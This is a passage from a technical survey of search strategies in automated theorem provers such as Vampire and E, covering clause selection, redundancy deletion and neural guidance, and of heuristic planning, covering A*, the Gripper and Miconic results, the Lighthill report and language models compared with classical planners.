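Plaisted constructed a family of problems to show that backward resolution cannot always avoid exponential growth. In these problems, every subgoal has two possible reductions, and the subgoals overlap. For size n, backward resolution must derive at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, whatever fixed order it uses for the subgoals. At n = 20, the problem has 420 basic statements, and backward resolution derives at least 524,288 clauses.

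The advantage of forward search depends on the form of the clauses. Reversing the sign of every statement turns forward hyperresolution into its backward counterpart, and Plaisted notes that it then performs as badly as backward resolution.

In *A note on the analysis of theorem-proving strategies*, Bonacina raises several objections to this model of search. The model leaves out the order in which a program makes its inferences, so two provers with the same rules but different search strategies get the same score. In first-order logic the search space is usually infinite, so its total size cannot distinguish between strategies. The model also cannot directly represent the deletion of redundant clauses, which can matter greatly in practice. Finally, the comparison between strategies is uneven, because one step of resolution adds every possible resolvent while one step of model elimination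 makes a single inference.

Bonacina also questions the worst-case examples. Plaisted's hard family contains no facts, so forward hyperresolution has no inferences to make and can stop after reading the clauses. Plaisted suggests that similar patterns occur in real searches but go unnoticed among thousands of clauses. Bonacina replies that this is difficult to verify and that Plaisted gives no concrete examples.

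These objections make the table less reliable as a forecast of how real provers will rank, but backward search still explodes. Plaisted set out to show that the family that is hard for backward search is easy for forward search, and deleting redundant clauses does not remove the explosion on that family. For someone choosing a strategy, a goal with many parts, and many axioms that could prove each part, is a useful warning that backward search may explode.

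### The conflict with ordering

Modern provers already restrict resolution in another way, by ranking statements in a fixed order and, in the simplest version, resolving only on the highest-ranked alternative in each clause. This restriction and set of support are each complete alone, but the combination may not be. For example, suppose P ranks above R, the set of support contains only "not R", and the other clauses are P and "not P or R". These three clauses contradict each other, but the prover can't take a single step. The ordering blocks resolving "not R" with "not P or R", because R is not the highest-ranked alternative in the second clause. Set of support blocks resolving P with "not P or R", because neither clause is in the set.

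With ordering alone, the program resolves P with "not P or R" to get R, which contradicts "not R". With set of support alone, it resolves "not R" with "not P or R" to get "not P", which contradicts P. With both restrictions, it can take neither route, and the search ends without a refutation. Set of support blocks the first route because it starts with two clauses from A, and ordering blocks the second because it resolves on R, which is not the highest-ranked alternative in "not P or R".

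Abandoning the ordering would hurt a prover's performance. Schulz writes that set of support is incompatible with discarding redundant clauses according to an ordering and with using equations to rewrite terms into simpler ones, two techniques critical to the success of leading provers. The given-clause algorithm, the main loop of most resolution provers, grew out of set of support, but a prover can run it with every clause supported, which removes the restriction.

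Some provers use the incomplete combination anyway. Reger and Suda (2017), in *Set of Support for Theory Reasoning*, ran the prover Vampire on the TPTP library in its competition mode, which tries many strategies in turn. Vampire solved 11,948 problems when some of those strategies used set of support and 11,613 when none did. Including set of support gained 422 problems and lost 87 others. Vampire also has a setting that lifts the ordering restriction for the clauses of A, which recovers some of the proofs that the incomplete combination misses, including the one in the example above.

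### Selecting axioms before the search

Another way to focus on the goal is to discard axioms that seem unrelated to it and run an ordinary prover on the rest. Plaisted and Yahya (2003), in *A relevance restriction strategy for automated deduction*, treat two clauses as linked if they can resolve with each other, and count the links between each axiom and the set of support. The program starts with the nearest axioms and gradually adds more distant ones. Any complete prover can search the selected clauses using its usual ordering and equality rules.

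A stricter version uses alternating paths, which must enter a clause through one alternative and leave through a different one. Plaisted proves that if a refutation lists n clauses, the clauses on alternating paths that start in the set of support and contain at most 2n − 2 clauses are enough for a refutation. n is unknown beforehand, but if the program keeps raising the limit on path length, it will eventually reach 2n − 2.

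Plaisted also proves that the set-of-support strategy uses exactly the clauses that some alternating path connects to the set of support. A program can therefore restrict itself to relevant clauses by selecting them before inference begins, without having to build the proof as one long chain of steps. In the ten-step example, a program could select the axioms by working back from p and then use hyperresolution to find the contradiction in three rounds.

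Plaisted reports tests from 1984 on about 3,000 clauses describing a map of part of the United States. For three queries, the program selected 22, 4 and 4 clauses, and the proofs needed 6, 4 and 4 of them. The program could select so few because the queries needed only short paths of three or four clauses. Axioms for a deep mathematical proof may lie much further away, and the number of clauses within a given distance can grow exponentially with that distance.

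Other methods compare the symbols in clauses instead of checking whether the clauses resolve. Meng and Paulson's filter for Sledgehammer, a tool that calls automated provers from the proof assistant Isabelle, accepts a clause if it shares enough symbols with clauses already accepted. The test becomes stricter as clauses get further from the conjecture. Sine Qua Non, which Vampire uses, gives particular weight to rare symbols and runs quickly even on very large sets. Sine Qua Non may treat P(a, b) and "not P(b, a)" as closely related, although they cannot resolve. MaLARea learns from earlier proofs which axioms tend to help with which symbols, then tries selections of different sizes under different time limits.

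A proof from the selected axioms is also a proof from the full set. But even if the prover shows that the selected axioms do not imply the conjecture, the full set may still imply it, because the selection may have left out a necessary axiom.

### Restricting only the theory axioms

Reger and Suda instead put the whole problem in the set of support and left only general axioms of arithmetic and similar theories in A. The prover adds these axioms itself, and they can swamp a search. In one test, Vampire ran for ten seconds on a problem with no refutation and generated 456,973 clauses, more than 98 per cent of which followed from the theory axioms alone.

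Forbidding all steps between theory axioms also blocks some useful ones. For example, Vampire's competition mode has to combine the laws of arithmetic with each other to refute the claim that 3x + 5y never equals 22. To see how often proofs need such combinations, Reger and Suda examined the 30,951 problems that Vampire solved in its default mode from a large library of problems with theories. About 92 per cent of the proofs used no theory axioms. Another 1,732 used theory axioms without combining them. Only 810 combined them, 48 of those to a depth of five or more.

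They therefore let Vampire combine theory axioms up to a chosen depth and had it delete anything deeper. With a limit of zero, Vampire solved 30,695 problems, fewer than in default mode. With a limit of five, it solved 31,257, or 306 more than in default mode. Pooling all the limits tested gave 31,784 solved problems.

The gain did not carry over to Vampire's competition mode, which already used other techniques for theories. With 30 minutes per problem, adding the limit of five reduced the number solved from 37,009 to 36,821, though the modified mode solved 66 problems that the unmodified mode had missed. A limit that works with one configuration may need adjusting for another.

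### Preferring clauses that share terms with the goal

A prover can also favour the goal without forbidding any inference. Twee, Nick Smallbone's prover for equations, does this by giving short names to terms in the conjecture. Suppose the conjecture contains f(f(a, b), b). Twee adds the definitions f(a, b) = c₁ and f(c₁, b) = c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are new constants. It can then rewrite the five-symbol term as the single symbol c₂. Provers usually process small clauses first, so clauses that share terms with the conjecture move forward in the queue.

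Schulz extended the method from equations to full first-order logic in the prover E. One version defined every variable-free compound term in the conjecture, and another defined only the largest ones, not the terms inside them. A third added no definitions and counted each such term as one symbol when scoring a clause. Schulz tested these versions on the same problems and with the same time limit as the baseline described earlier.

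| Version of E | Proofs found | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7,627 | 8,600 |
| Definitions for all goal terms | 8,404 | 9,386 |
| Definitions for the largest goal terms | 7,744 | 8,716 |
| Adjusted scoring, no definitions | 8,038 | 9,010 |

The best version settled 786 more problems than the baseline, and nearly all of the gain came from proofs. The adjusted scoring, which was designed to reproduce the effect of changing the order in which E processes clauses, gained 410, so that effect explains only part of the improvement. Schulz found that the definitions sometimes also combine with other clauses to produce useful special cases.

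Together, the four versions settled 9,804 problems, 418 more than the best version alone, so favouring the goal still made some problems harder to settle within the time limit. The definitions change the problem itself and so affect the whole run. The adjusted score is more flexible, because E can use it to choose some clauses and other criteria to choose the rest.

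## Discarding clauses and choosing the next one

The definitions that Schulz added to E work partly by changing which clause the prover processes next. Schulz notes that specialists generally consider this choice the most important one in such a prover. Provers also save much work by deleting clauses that cannot help, and some delete clauses because they won't have time to use them.

### The given-clause algorithm

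Most resolution provers keep two lists of clauses. The active list holds the clauses that the prover has already combined with one another, and the passive list holds those still waiting. At the start, the active list is empty and all the input clauses are on the passive list. The prover then follows these steps:

1. If the passive list is empty, stop, because there is nothing new to derive.
2. Choose a clause from the passive list, called the given clause, and move it to the active list.
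3. Apply every inference rule to the given clause, both alone and together with the other active clauses.
4. Simplify each new clause using the clauses already kept, and discard it if they make it unnecessary. If the empty clause appears, stop, because this completes a refutation.
5. Use the remaining new clauses to simplify or delete older ones, then put the new and simplified clauses on the passive list.
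6. If the time or memory limit has passed, stop without an answer. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A run can therefore end with a refutation, an empty passive list or an exhausted budget. An empty passive list shows that no refutation exists, provided the inference rules are complete and the prover deleted only redundant clauses.

Vampire discarded most of the clauses it generated when solving a textbook exercise from Kovács and Voronkov's *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*. The exercise is to prove that x·y = y·x in any group where x·x = e for every x, with e the identity element. Vampire found a proof in 0.007 seconds after generating 194 clauses. Only 35 of these reached the passive list, and Vampire selected 14 of those 35.

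### Mixing age and weight

A selection rule is fair if it eventually selects every clause that the prover never deletes. Without fairness, the prover could postpone a necessary clause forever and miss a refutation that its inference rules allow.

Provers usually rank clauses by age and by weight, the number of symbols in a clause. Light clauses are attractive because they take less compute to process and are closer to the empty clause, which has no symbols. But a prover that always takes the lightest clause can leave a heavy one unprocessed for a very long time. Provers usually avoid this by alternating between the two rankings in a fixed ratio.

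Suppose a prover starts with four clauses and needs the last one for the refutation:

1. P(a), with 2 symbols
2. not P(x) or P(f(x)), with 5 symbols
3. not P(x) or P(g(x)), with 5 symbols
4. a long clause with 30 symbols

With an age-weight ratio of 1:2, the prover takes the oldest passive clause once, then the lightest twice, and repeats. If two clauses have the same weight, it takes the older one.

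| Turn | Chosen by | Clause | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | P(a) | 2 |
| 2 | weight | not P(x) or P(f(x)) | 5 |
| 3 | weight | P(f(a)) | 3 |
| 4 | age | not P(x) or P(g(x)) | 5 |
| 5 | weight | P(g(a)) | 3 |
| 6 | weight | P(f(f(a))) | 4 |
| 7 | age | the long clause | 30 |

If the prover selected by weight alone, it would select every fact such as P(f(g(a))) with fewer than 30 symbols before the long clause, and there are 2²⁸ − 1 of these, about 268 million. With the 1:2 ratio, the prover selects a clause that joins the list behind k older ones within 3(k + 1) turns.

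Selecting clauses by weight alone is still fair in theory. Schulz points out that selection is fair if each size limit allows only finitely many clauses, ignoring copies that differ only in variable names. That guarantee is of little use when a search has to finish within seconds.

The best ratio depends on the problem. Schulz's baseline for E takes ten clauses by weight for each one by age, while Vampire's default takes equal numbers. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) tuned Vampire separately for problems from the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, and the best settings took four and sixteen clauses by age, respectively, for each one by weight. *Old or Heavy?* reports that a well-chosen fixed ratio can make Vampire much faster on a given problem, and that changing the ratio during the search can make it faster still.

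### Subsumption

One clause subsumes another if some replacement for its variables turns it into all or part of the other. The prover can then delete the more specific clause. If the prover in the example above derived P(x), it could delete all 268 million facts about particular terms. It could also delete the two rules, because P(f(x)) and P(g(x)) are special cases of P(x).

In forward subsumption, a prover deletes a new clause if an existing one subsumes it. In backward subsumption, it deletes existing clauses that a new one subsumes. On the group exercise, Vampire made 65 forward deletions and one backward deletion. Checking subsumption is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Provers do it anyway because deleting a clause also prevents all the inferences that would have followed from it.

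### Rewriting and superposition

Equations add another source of growth, because a prover can use them to replace terms anywhere in a clause. In the group exercise, Vampire combined x·x = e with the associative law, (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). Setting y to x turns the left side into (x·x)·z, and replacing x·x with e gives

e·z = x·(x·z)

The axiom e·x = x then simplifies the left side, leaving z = x·(x·z). Vampire keeps this equation and deletes the longer one. Replacing a clause with a simpler version in this way is called rewriting, or demodulation. Without it, a prover could accumulate P(a), P(e·a), P(e·(e·a)) and so on, none of which subsumes any other.

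The prover ranks terms in a fixed order and replaces a term only with a lower-ranked one, so rewriting can't go in circles. In the Knuth–Bendix ordering, a common choice, a variable-free term ranks below any term with more symbols. The order must also rule out endless descent, so that every chain of rewriting steps ends. Some equations, such as x·y = y·x, have no side that is always lower. The prover can still use such an equation when the result ranks lower. For example, if a·b ranks below b·a, it can turn b·a into a·b but not back.

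The step that produced e·z = x·(x·z) is an example of superposition, which uses unification to find terms it can replace and keeps both original clauses. The superposition calculus adds this rule to resolution and restricts both with the ordering. Superposition never replaces a term with a higher-ranked one, rewrites the lower side of an equation, or replaces a bare variable.

From the equation f(a) = a and the fact P(a), an unrestricted prover could keep replacing a with f(a), deriving P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on forever. Superposition derives none of these, because f(a) ranks above a.

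The prover uses the same ordering to resolve only on the highest-ranked alternative in each clause. On the chain of 20 statements from the previous section, this cuts the number of derived clauses from 210 to 20 under any ranking, because the prover cancels each statement only once.

### When deletion is safe

A clause is redundant if it follows from lower-ranked clauses that the prover already has. Deleting it is safe because those clauses can supply anything it could contribute to a refutation. If the prover later deletes one of them as redundant, still lower-ranked clauses must imply it. The order allows no endless descent, so every deleted clause ultimately follows from clauses that the prover keeps. Kovács and Voronkov state the resulting guarantee that if the input is contradictory, a fair search using superposition will derive the empty clause even if it deletes redundant clauses.

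No program can recognise every redundant clause, since that would require deciding whether an arbitrary clause follows from others. Vampire therefore uses fast tests that catch only some redundant clauses (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, *The Vampire Diary*, 2025).

Deleting subsumed clauses needs an additional justification. Waldmann, Tourret and colleagues write in *A Comprehensive Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving* that the standard definition of redundancy does not allow a prover to delete P(a) because of P(x). The definition compares variable-free instances, and the relevant instance of P(x) is P(a), which does not rank below itself. One can extend the definition to allow such deletions if there is no endless chain of clauses, each strictly more general than the one before. First-order logic meets this condition, but higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions,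 does not. *Superposition with Lambdas* (2021) therefore had to define its redundancy criterion carefully to justify deleting subsumed clauses.

A prover can miss a refutation if it applies even a sound deletion rule in the wrong order. Suppose "not P(a)" is active, P(x) is waiting, and the search keeps deriving copies of P(x) with new variable names. Each copy subsumes all the others. If each new copy deletes the old one and joins the end of the queue, a prover that selects clauses by age may never reach any of them, although P(x) and "not P(a)" are one step from a contradiction. Bonacina notes that provers avoid this by applying forward subsumption before backward subsumption, so the old copy deletes the new one and keeps its place in the queue.

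A fixed weight limit is riskier. In the earlier example, a limit of 29 symbols would delete the long clause, which the only refutation depends on. Any refutation the prover finds after discarding such a clause is still valid, but if the passive list runs out, the prover has to report "unknown".

*Given Clause Loops* (Blanchette, Qiu and Tourret, 2024) presents completeness proofs, checked in Isabelle, for four versions of the given-clause algorithm. The proofs assume that the inference rules are complete and the queues are fair, so they do not cover a prover that deletes clauses to meet a deadline.

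### The limited resource strategy

The passive list is often more than a hundred times as long as the active one. The Otter version of the algorithm, named after a prover, uses both lists to simplify new clauses, so a long passive list slows it down. The Discount version, also named after a prover, uses only the active list, so it processes clauses faster but misses some useful simplifications.

Riazanov and Voronkov (2001), in *Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning*, describe a third option for runs with a time limit. Their limited resource strategy follows the Otter version but discards clauses the prover is unlikely to reach before the deadline. Vampire measures how long it takes to process each given clause and estimates how this will change as the lists grow. It then sets a weight limit, deletes passive clauses above it, and rejects new clauses that exceed it. Vampire updates the estimate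 and the limit during the run.

Suppose six seconds remain and each given clause takes three milliseconds to process. Vampire can select at most 2,000 more clauses, and probably fewer, because processing usually slows down. If 150,000 clauses are waiting, at least 148,000 of them will never be selected. Storing them and checking new clauses against them takes time that Vampire could spend on the clauses it will reach.

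Riazanov and Voronkov report a significant improvement over both the Otter version and versions that do not simplify with passive clauses. Kovács and Voronkov write that if Vampire needs ten seconds to find a proof with no time limit, it will usually find one with a limit of nine seconds. It sometimes found a proof when the limit was less than 5 per cent of the time it needed with no limit.

However, the strategy is incomplete. Vampire may underestimate how far it will get and delete a clause it needs. It may also delete a clause that would never have been selected but would have simplified others. As with a fixed weight limit, Vampire can no longer report that no refutation exists. Changing the time limit also changes which clauses Vampire keeps, so the first 30 seconds of a 60-second run can differ from a 30-second run.

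### Learning from past proofs

Age and weight are crude predictors of whether a clause will be useful. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, replaced them with a neural network that scores each clause. Vampire keeps the passive clauses in a single queue and always selects the one with the highest score. It doesn't reserve a fixed share of turns for the oldest clause, so the selection rule no longer guarantees fairness.

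The network processes the whole input problem once and computes a list of numbers to represent each symbol and input clause. It ignores the names of symbols, because the same name can mean different things in different problems. As Vampire derives new clauses, one part of the network combines these numbers according to how each clause is built from its terms, and another part follows the clause's derivation. A final part combines both results with simple measurements, including age and weight, to produce the score.

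Training alternates between proving and learning:

1. Vampire attempts a set of training problems, using its ordinary selection rule in the first round.
2. For each proof it finds, it repeats the run and records the passive list at every selection, marking the clauses that ended up in the proof.
3. Training adjusts the network to give the marked clauses higher scores than the others on the same list.
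4. Vampire attempts the problems again with the adjusted network, which gives it new proofs to learn from.

For step 3, Suda converts scores into probabilities. A clause with score s has weight eˢ (e ≈ 2.718), and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the waiting clauses. If three clauses are waiting with equal scores, each has a probability of 1/3. Raising one clause's score by 2 increases its probability to about 0.79. Training increases the average log probability of the marked clauses.

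Suda trained the network on 15,000 TPTP problems and tested it on the remaining 4,477, with a limit of about ten seconds each. The best version solved 20 per cent more of the test problems than Vampire's default strategy, even though running the network took about a third of the time. On problems solved both with and without guidance, a guided version needed on average 5.5 times fewer selections. In a longer experiment on the whole library, guided runs also solved 49 problems that no prover had been recorded as solving.

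Chvalovský and colleagues extended the tests to problems from three proof assistants, training a separate network for each collection. They limited each problem to 32 billion processor instructions, which took about 12 seconds on their servers. Counting instructions gives more consistent results than measuring time when many runs share a machine.

| Collection | Problems | Solved by default | Solved with guidance | Gain |
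|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP, training problems | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar, unseen problems | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle, unseen problems | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq, unseen problems | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The TPTP result comes from the same problems that the network trained on, so Suda's 20 per cent is a better guide to its performance on new TPTP problems. On Coq, for example, the gain was 248 per cent on the training problems but 93.5 per cent on unseen ones. The Mizar problems were easier than a user's might be, because each came with only the earlier results that the human-written proof had used.

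The 12-second limit doesn't include training time. For TPTP, training took 25 rounds of about 90 minutes each, or roughly a day and a half, on a server using up to 120 processor cores. That is at most 4,500 core-hours, or about 1.9 core-hours for each of the 2,353 additional problems solved. The training computation per problem falls if people reuse the network and it works on their problems too.

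### Where the guidance stops helping

The networks did not transfer well between collections. As each one improved on its own collection, it got worse on the others, and in every case but one it ended up solving fewer problems there than unguided Vampire. The exception was the TPTP network, which beat unguided Vampire on Mizar problems. But TPTP includes 1,840 problems taken from Mizar, and when Chvalovský and colleagues trained a network without them, it also solved fewer Mizar problems than unguided Vampire.

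They suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with the way each collection encodes its problems. For instance, the Mizar and Isabelle collections express the types of objects differently, which gives the network very different input. Examining individual problems did not reveal a single main cause. Training one network on all four collections took 17 days and largely solved the problem, with results between 95.3 and 101.4 per cent of the specialised networks' results. A gain on one collection is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another, unless the training included similar problems.

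Good clause selection can partly make up for weaker restrictions on inference. Without the ordering restrictions, Vampire solved 40.4 per cent of the TPTP problems, compared with 55.3 per cent for the default. A trained network raised the unrestricted version to 61.3 per cent. But the default with its own network reached 70.3 per cent, so the restrictions still helped when a network chose the clauses.

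The gains shrink when Vampire can try a portfolio of many strategies in turn. Chvalovský and colleagues trained a network for each of five strategies chosen to complement one another. With guidance, the strategies solved an average of 24 per cent more TPTP problems each, but the number solved by at least one of the five rose by only 13.9 per cent, from 10,719 to 12,207, because another strategy could already solve many of the problems that guidance added to one.

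They then spent 20 days searching for more strategies, with and without guidance. A portfolio that could use both kinds covered 4.1 per cent more problems than one limited to unguided strategies. The advantage was larger on a short budget. After 32 billion instructions, the combined portfolio had solved 76.1 per cent of the problems and the unguided one 67.8 per cent, a relative gain of 12.2 per cent.

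## Searching for plans with a heuristic

A prover choosing its next clause can judge how close it is to a proof only by rough signs, such as the clauses' age and weight. A planning program can often estimate how many steps remain, and researchers have worked out how much search such an estimate saves.

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state lists the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that has to deliver a package to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload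 it.

The truck can be in two places and the package in three (either city or the truck), so this problem has six states. With one truck, c cities and p packages, there are c × (c + 1)ᵖ states. For five cities:

| Packages | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 38,880 |
| 10 | about 300 million |
| 20 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Listing the states for 20 packages would take about seven months at a billion states a second. Yet the problem is easy. If the truck can drive directly between any two cities, it can deliver the packages one at a time, with at most four actions each.

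### What PSPACE-completeness means

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

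A program can solve planning problems with limited memory by repeatedly splitting the search in half. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. The program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way, reusing the first half's memory for the second. It never stores more than about n halfway states at once, though the running time can be enormous. Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE by turning the rules of any computer with limited memory into actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input.

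The result still holds if every action has at most two preconditions, neither negated, and two effects. The truck's actions fit this description. Loading, for instance, requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, puts the package in the truck and removes it from the city. An easy problem and a practically impossible one can therefore have actions of the same form. If PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, then no planner is fast on every input. The result doesn't show how common the hard inputs are or whether a particular warehouse's planning problem is one of them.

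Bylander also identified some easy classes of planning problems. Planning takes polynomial time if each action has one effect and no negated preconditions. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, belongs to this class. The robot can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is still intractable under the same restrictions.

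### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard method for finding a shortest plan with the help of a heuristic. For each state it reaches, it adds g, the number of actions taken so far, to h, the heuristic's estimate of the number still needed. The sum, f, estimates the length of a complete plan through that state. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates. The search runs as follows:

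1. Put the initial state on a waiting list with g = 0.
2. Remove the state with the lowest f. If it satisfies the goal, stop and return the plan that led to it.
3. Otherwise expand the state, which means generating every state one action away.
4. Calculate f for each new state and add it to the list, unless the search has already reached it in as few actions.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, no plan exists.

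In the delivery example, a simple heuristic counts two actions for a package that still needs loading and unloading, and one for a package already in the truck. It ignores driving, so it never overestimates the number of actions left.

| State | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and package in Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Package in the truck, in Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty truck in London | 1 | 2 | 3 |
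| Package in the truck, in London | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Package delivered | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A* expands the first two states, which leaves two with f = 3. If it breaks ties in favour of the lower h, it expands the state with the loaded truck in London, reaches the goal and stops without expanding the state with the empty truck. The plan is a shortest one, because every state left to expand has an f of at least 3 and an admissible heuristic never overestimates the length of a plan.

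To guarantee a shortest plan, A* has to expand every state it can reach whose f is below the length of that plan, because any of them might lead to a shorter one. Many planners give up the guarantee and accept any valid plan, an approach called satisficing planning. Greedy best-first search, for example, ranks states by h alone.

### How much an accurate heuristic saves

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A**, analysed a version of A* that uses iterative deepening to save memory. Let P(m) be the share of states with a heuristic value of m or less. If the search allows plans of up to k steps, it expands a state at depth i only if h is at most k − i. With branching factor b, the total is about

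P(k) + b × P(k − 1) + b² × P(k − 2) + … + bᵏ × P(0)

Raising k by one multiplies this sum by about b, the same factor as in a search with no heuristic. The heuristic reduces the effective depth by a constant but does not change the branching factor. Suppose b is 10 and nearly every state has a heuristic value of 5. A search to depth 15 then expands about as many states as a blind search to depth 10. At a billion states a second, this cuts the search time from 12 days to 10 seconds, but each additional step in the solution still multiplies the time by ten.

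This analysis assumes that the spread of heuristic values stays the same as problems get deeper. Alexander Russell and colleagues prove that a heuristic can reduce the effective branching factor of A* on a tree if its error is a small enough fraction of the true distance and there are few near-optimal solutions. For example, suppose the heuristic always gives 90 per cent of the true distance, and a wrong turn leads k steps off the only correct path, so that going there and back adds 2k steps. A* continues down the wrong branch only while 2k is less than a tenth of the distance from its current position to the goal. This means k must be less than one nineteenth of the distance that remained at the wrong turn, and the exponent in the number of nodes searched shrinks in proportion.

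In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found that some common planning heuristics usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, while others can be too low by arbitrarily large factors.

### When almost perfect is not enough

Ira Pohl proved in 1977 that on a tree with a fixed branching factor and a single goal, the number of states A* expands grows only in proportion to the depth if the heuristic is never wrong by more than one or two steps. But Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that even with such a heuristic, the explosion remains in many standard planning problems, where different sequences of actions lead to the same state.

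Their clearest example is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries n balls from one room to another. The number of reachable states is

2 × (2ⁿ + 2n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻²)

The first 2 is for the robot's location, and the three terms in brackets cover the cases where it holds no balls, one ball and two balls. Helmert and Röger used the true remaining distance minus a constant as the heuristic and counted the states that A* would have to expand.

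| Balls | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Expanded, error of 1 | Expanded, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

The robot can carry the balls in any order, and each order passes through different states. With an even number of balls, about half of all states lie on some shortest plan. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by one step, each of those states looks as if it might lead to a plan one step shorter, so A* has to check them all. With an error of three, A* does almost as much work as breadth-first search.

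In Miconic, an elevator collects passengers and takes them to their floors. For one family of these problems with 20 passengers, A* with a heuristic error of four must expand about 99.97 per cent of 73 billion states. In the blocks world, moving the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom requires at least 103 million expansions even with an error of one. Helmert and Röger say that similar theorems hold for most comparable benchmark domains, including Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes move packages. Their measurements confirmed the growth in Gripper and Miconic but were less conclusive for the blocks world and Logistics.

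These results apply to planners that must prove no shorter plan exists. Two leading optimal planners solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while FF, a satisficing planner, which doesn't have to find the shortest plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Recognising symmetry would help the optimal planners, but better heuristic estimates would hardly help. If the planner treats the balls as interchangeable, and likewise the robot's arms, the 16-ball problem has only 96 states.

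### Subgoals and abstraction

Splitting a problem into subgoals reduces the exponent, as the halfway point did in the earlier depth-20 example. If subgoals divide a plan of length d into k equal parts, the work falls from about bᵈ to k × bᵈᐟᵏ, so four parts would cut the 10²⁰ positions in that example to 400,000.

The delivery problem is easy to split into a separate problem for each package. Each has at most 30 states, or 600 for all 20 packages, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for the whole problem. However, the resulting plan can have up to 80 actions, whereas a truck that can hold all the packages could collect them on one tour and deliver them on another in at most 48. The independence that lets separate planning use so little computation also makes optimal search over the whole problem need much more, because a shortest plan can interleave independent tasks in exponentially many ways.

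Subgoals interfere when achieving one undoes another. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the robot first puts A on B, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it first puts B on C, A is buried under both B and C. Richard Korf calls subgoals serializable if the program can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. Here neither order works, so the program has to plan for both subgoals together.

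With abstraction, a planner finds subgoals by first solving a simpler version of the problem. It might ignore fuel, choose a route and then add refuelling stops. This works well if the planner can turn every abstract plan into a real one. Bylander notes that Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang call this property downward refinement. Without it, the planner may have to return to the abstract problem and try again. If each of k stages has r versions and failures appear only at the end, it may have to try rᵏ combinations, so the search again grows exponentially with k.

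### The Lighthill report

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the best-known argument that combinatorial explosion would defeat general problem-solvers. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey AI as an outsider. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on a failure to recognise what the explosion implied for programs with a large store of knowledge. In theorem proving, he wrote, it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

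Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their programmers built in detailed knowledge of each problem. DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from mass spectrometer readings, was one of the successes. Lighthill thought chess programs played at the level of an experienced amateur, and credited even that to human skill in designing the rules for evaluating positions. His report severely damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

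John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. But he argued that the need for knowledge was no reason to abandon the field, because how to represent knowledge in a computer was itself a central research problem. He also thought any solver, human or machine, needed to be able to divide a problem into weakly connected parts.

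FF, a later planner, calculates its heuristic from the description of the actions by ignoring the facts they make false, so Lighthill was wrong that an effective heuristic must draw on human experience of the particular problem. But knowledge of the problem can make a large difference. Helmert and Röger cite a Sokoban program that solved 5 of 90 standard box-pushing puzzles with basic heuristic search, and 57 after its designers added further techniques, many of them specific to Sokoban.

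### Language models as planners

Language models use knowledge from their training data, and by early 2026 the best of them could compete with specialised planners. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. A second test replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

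| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

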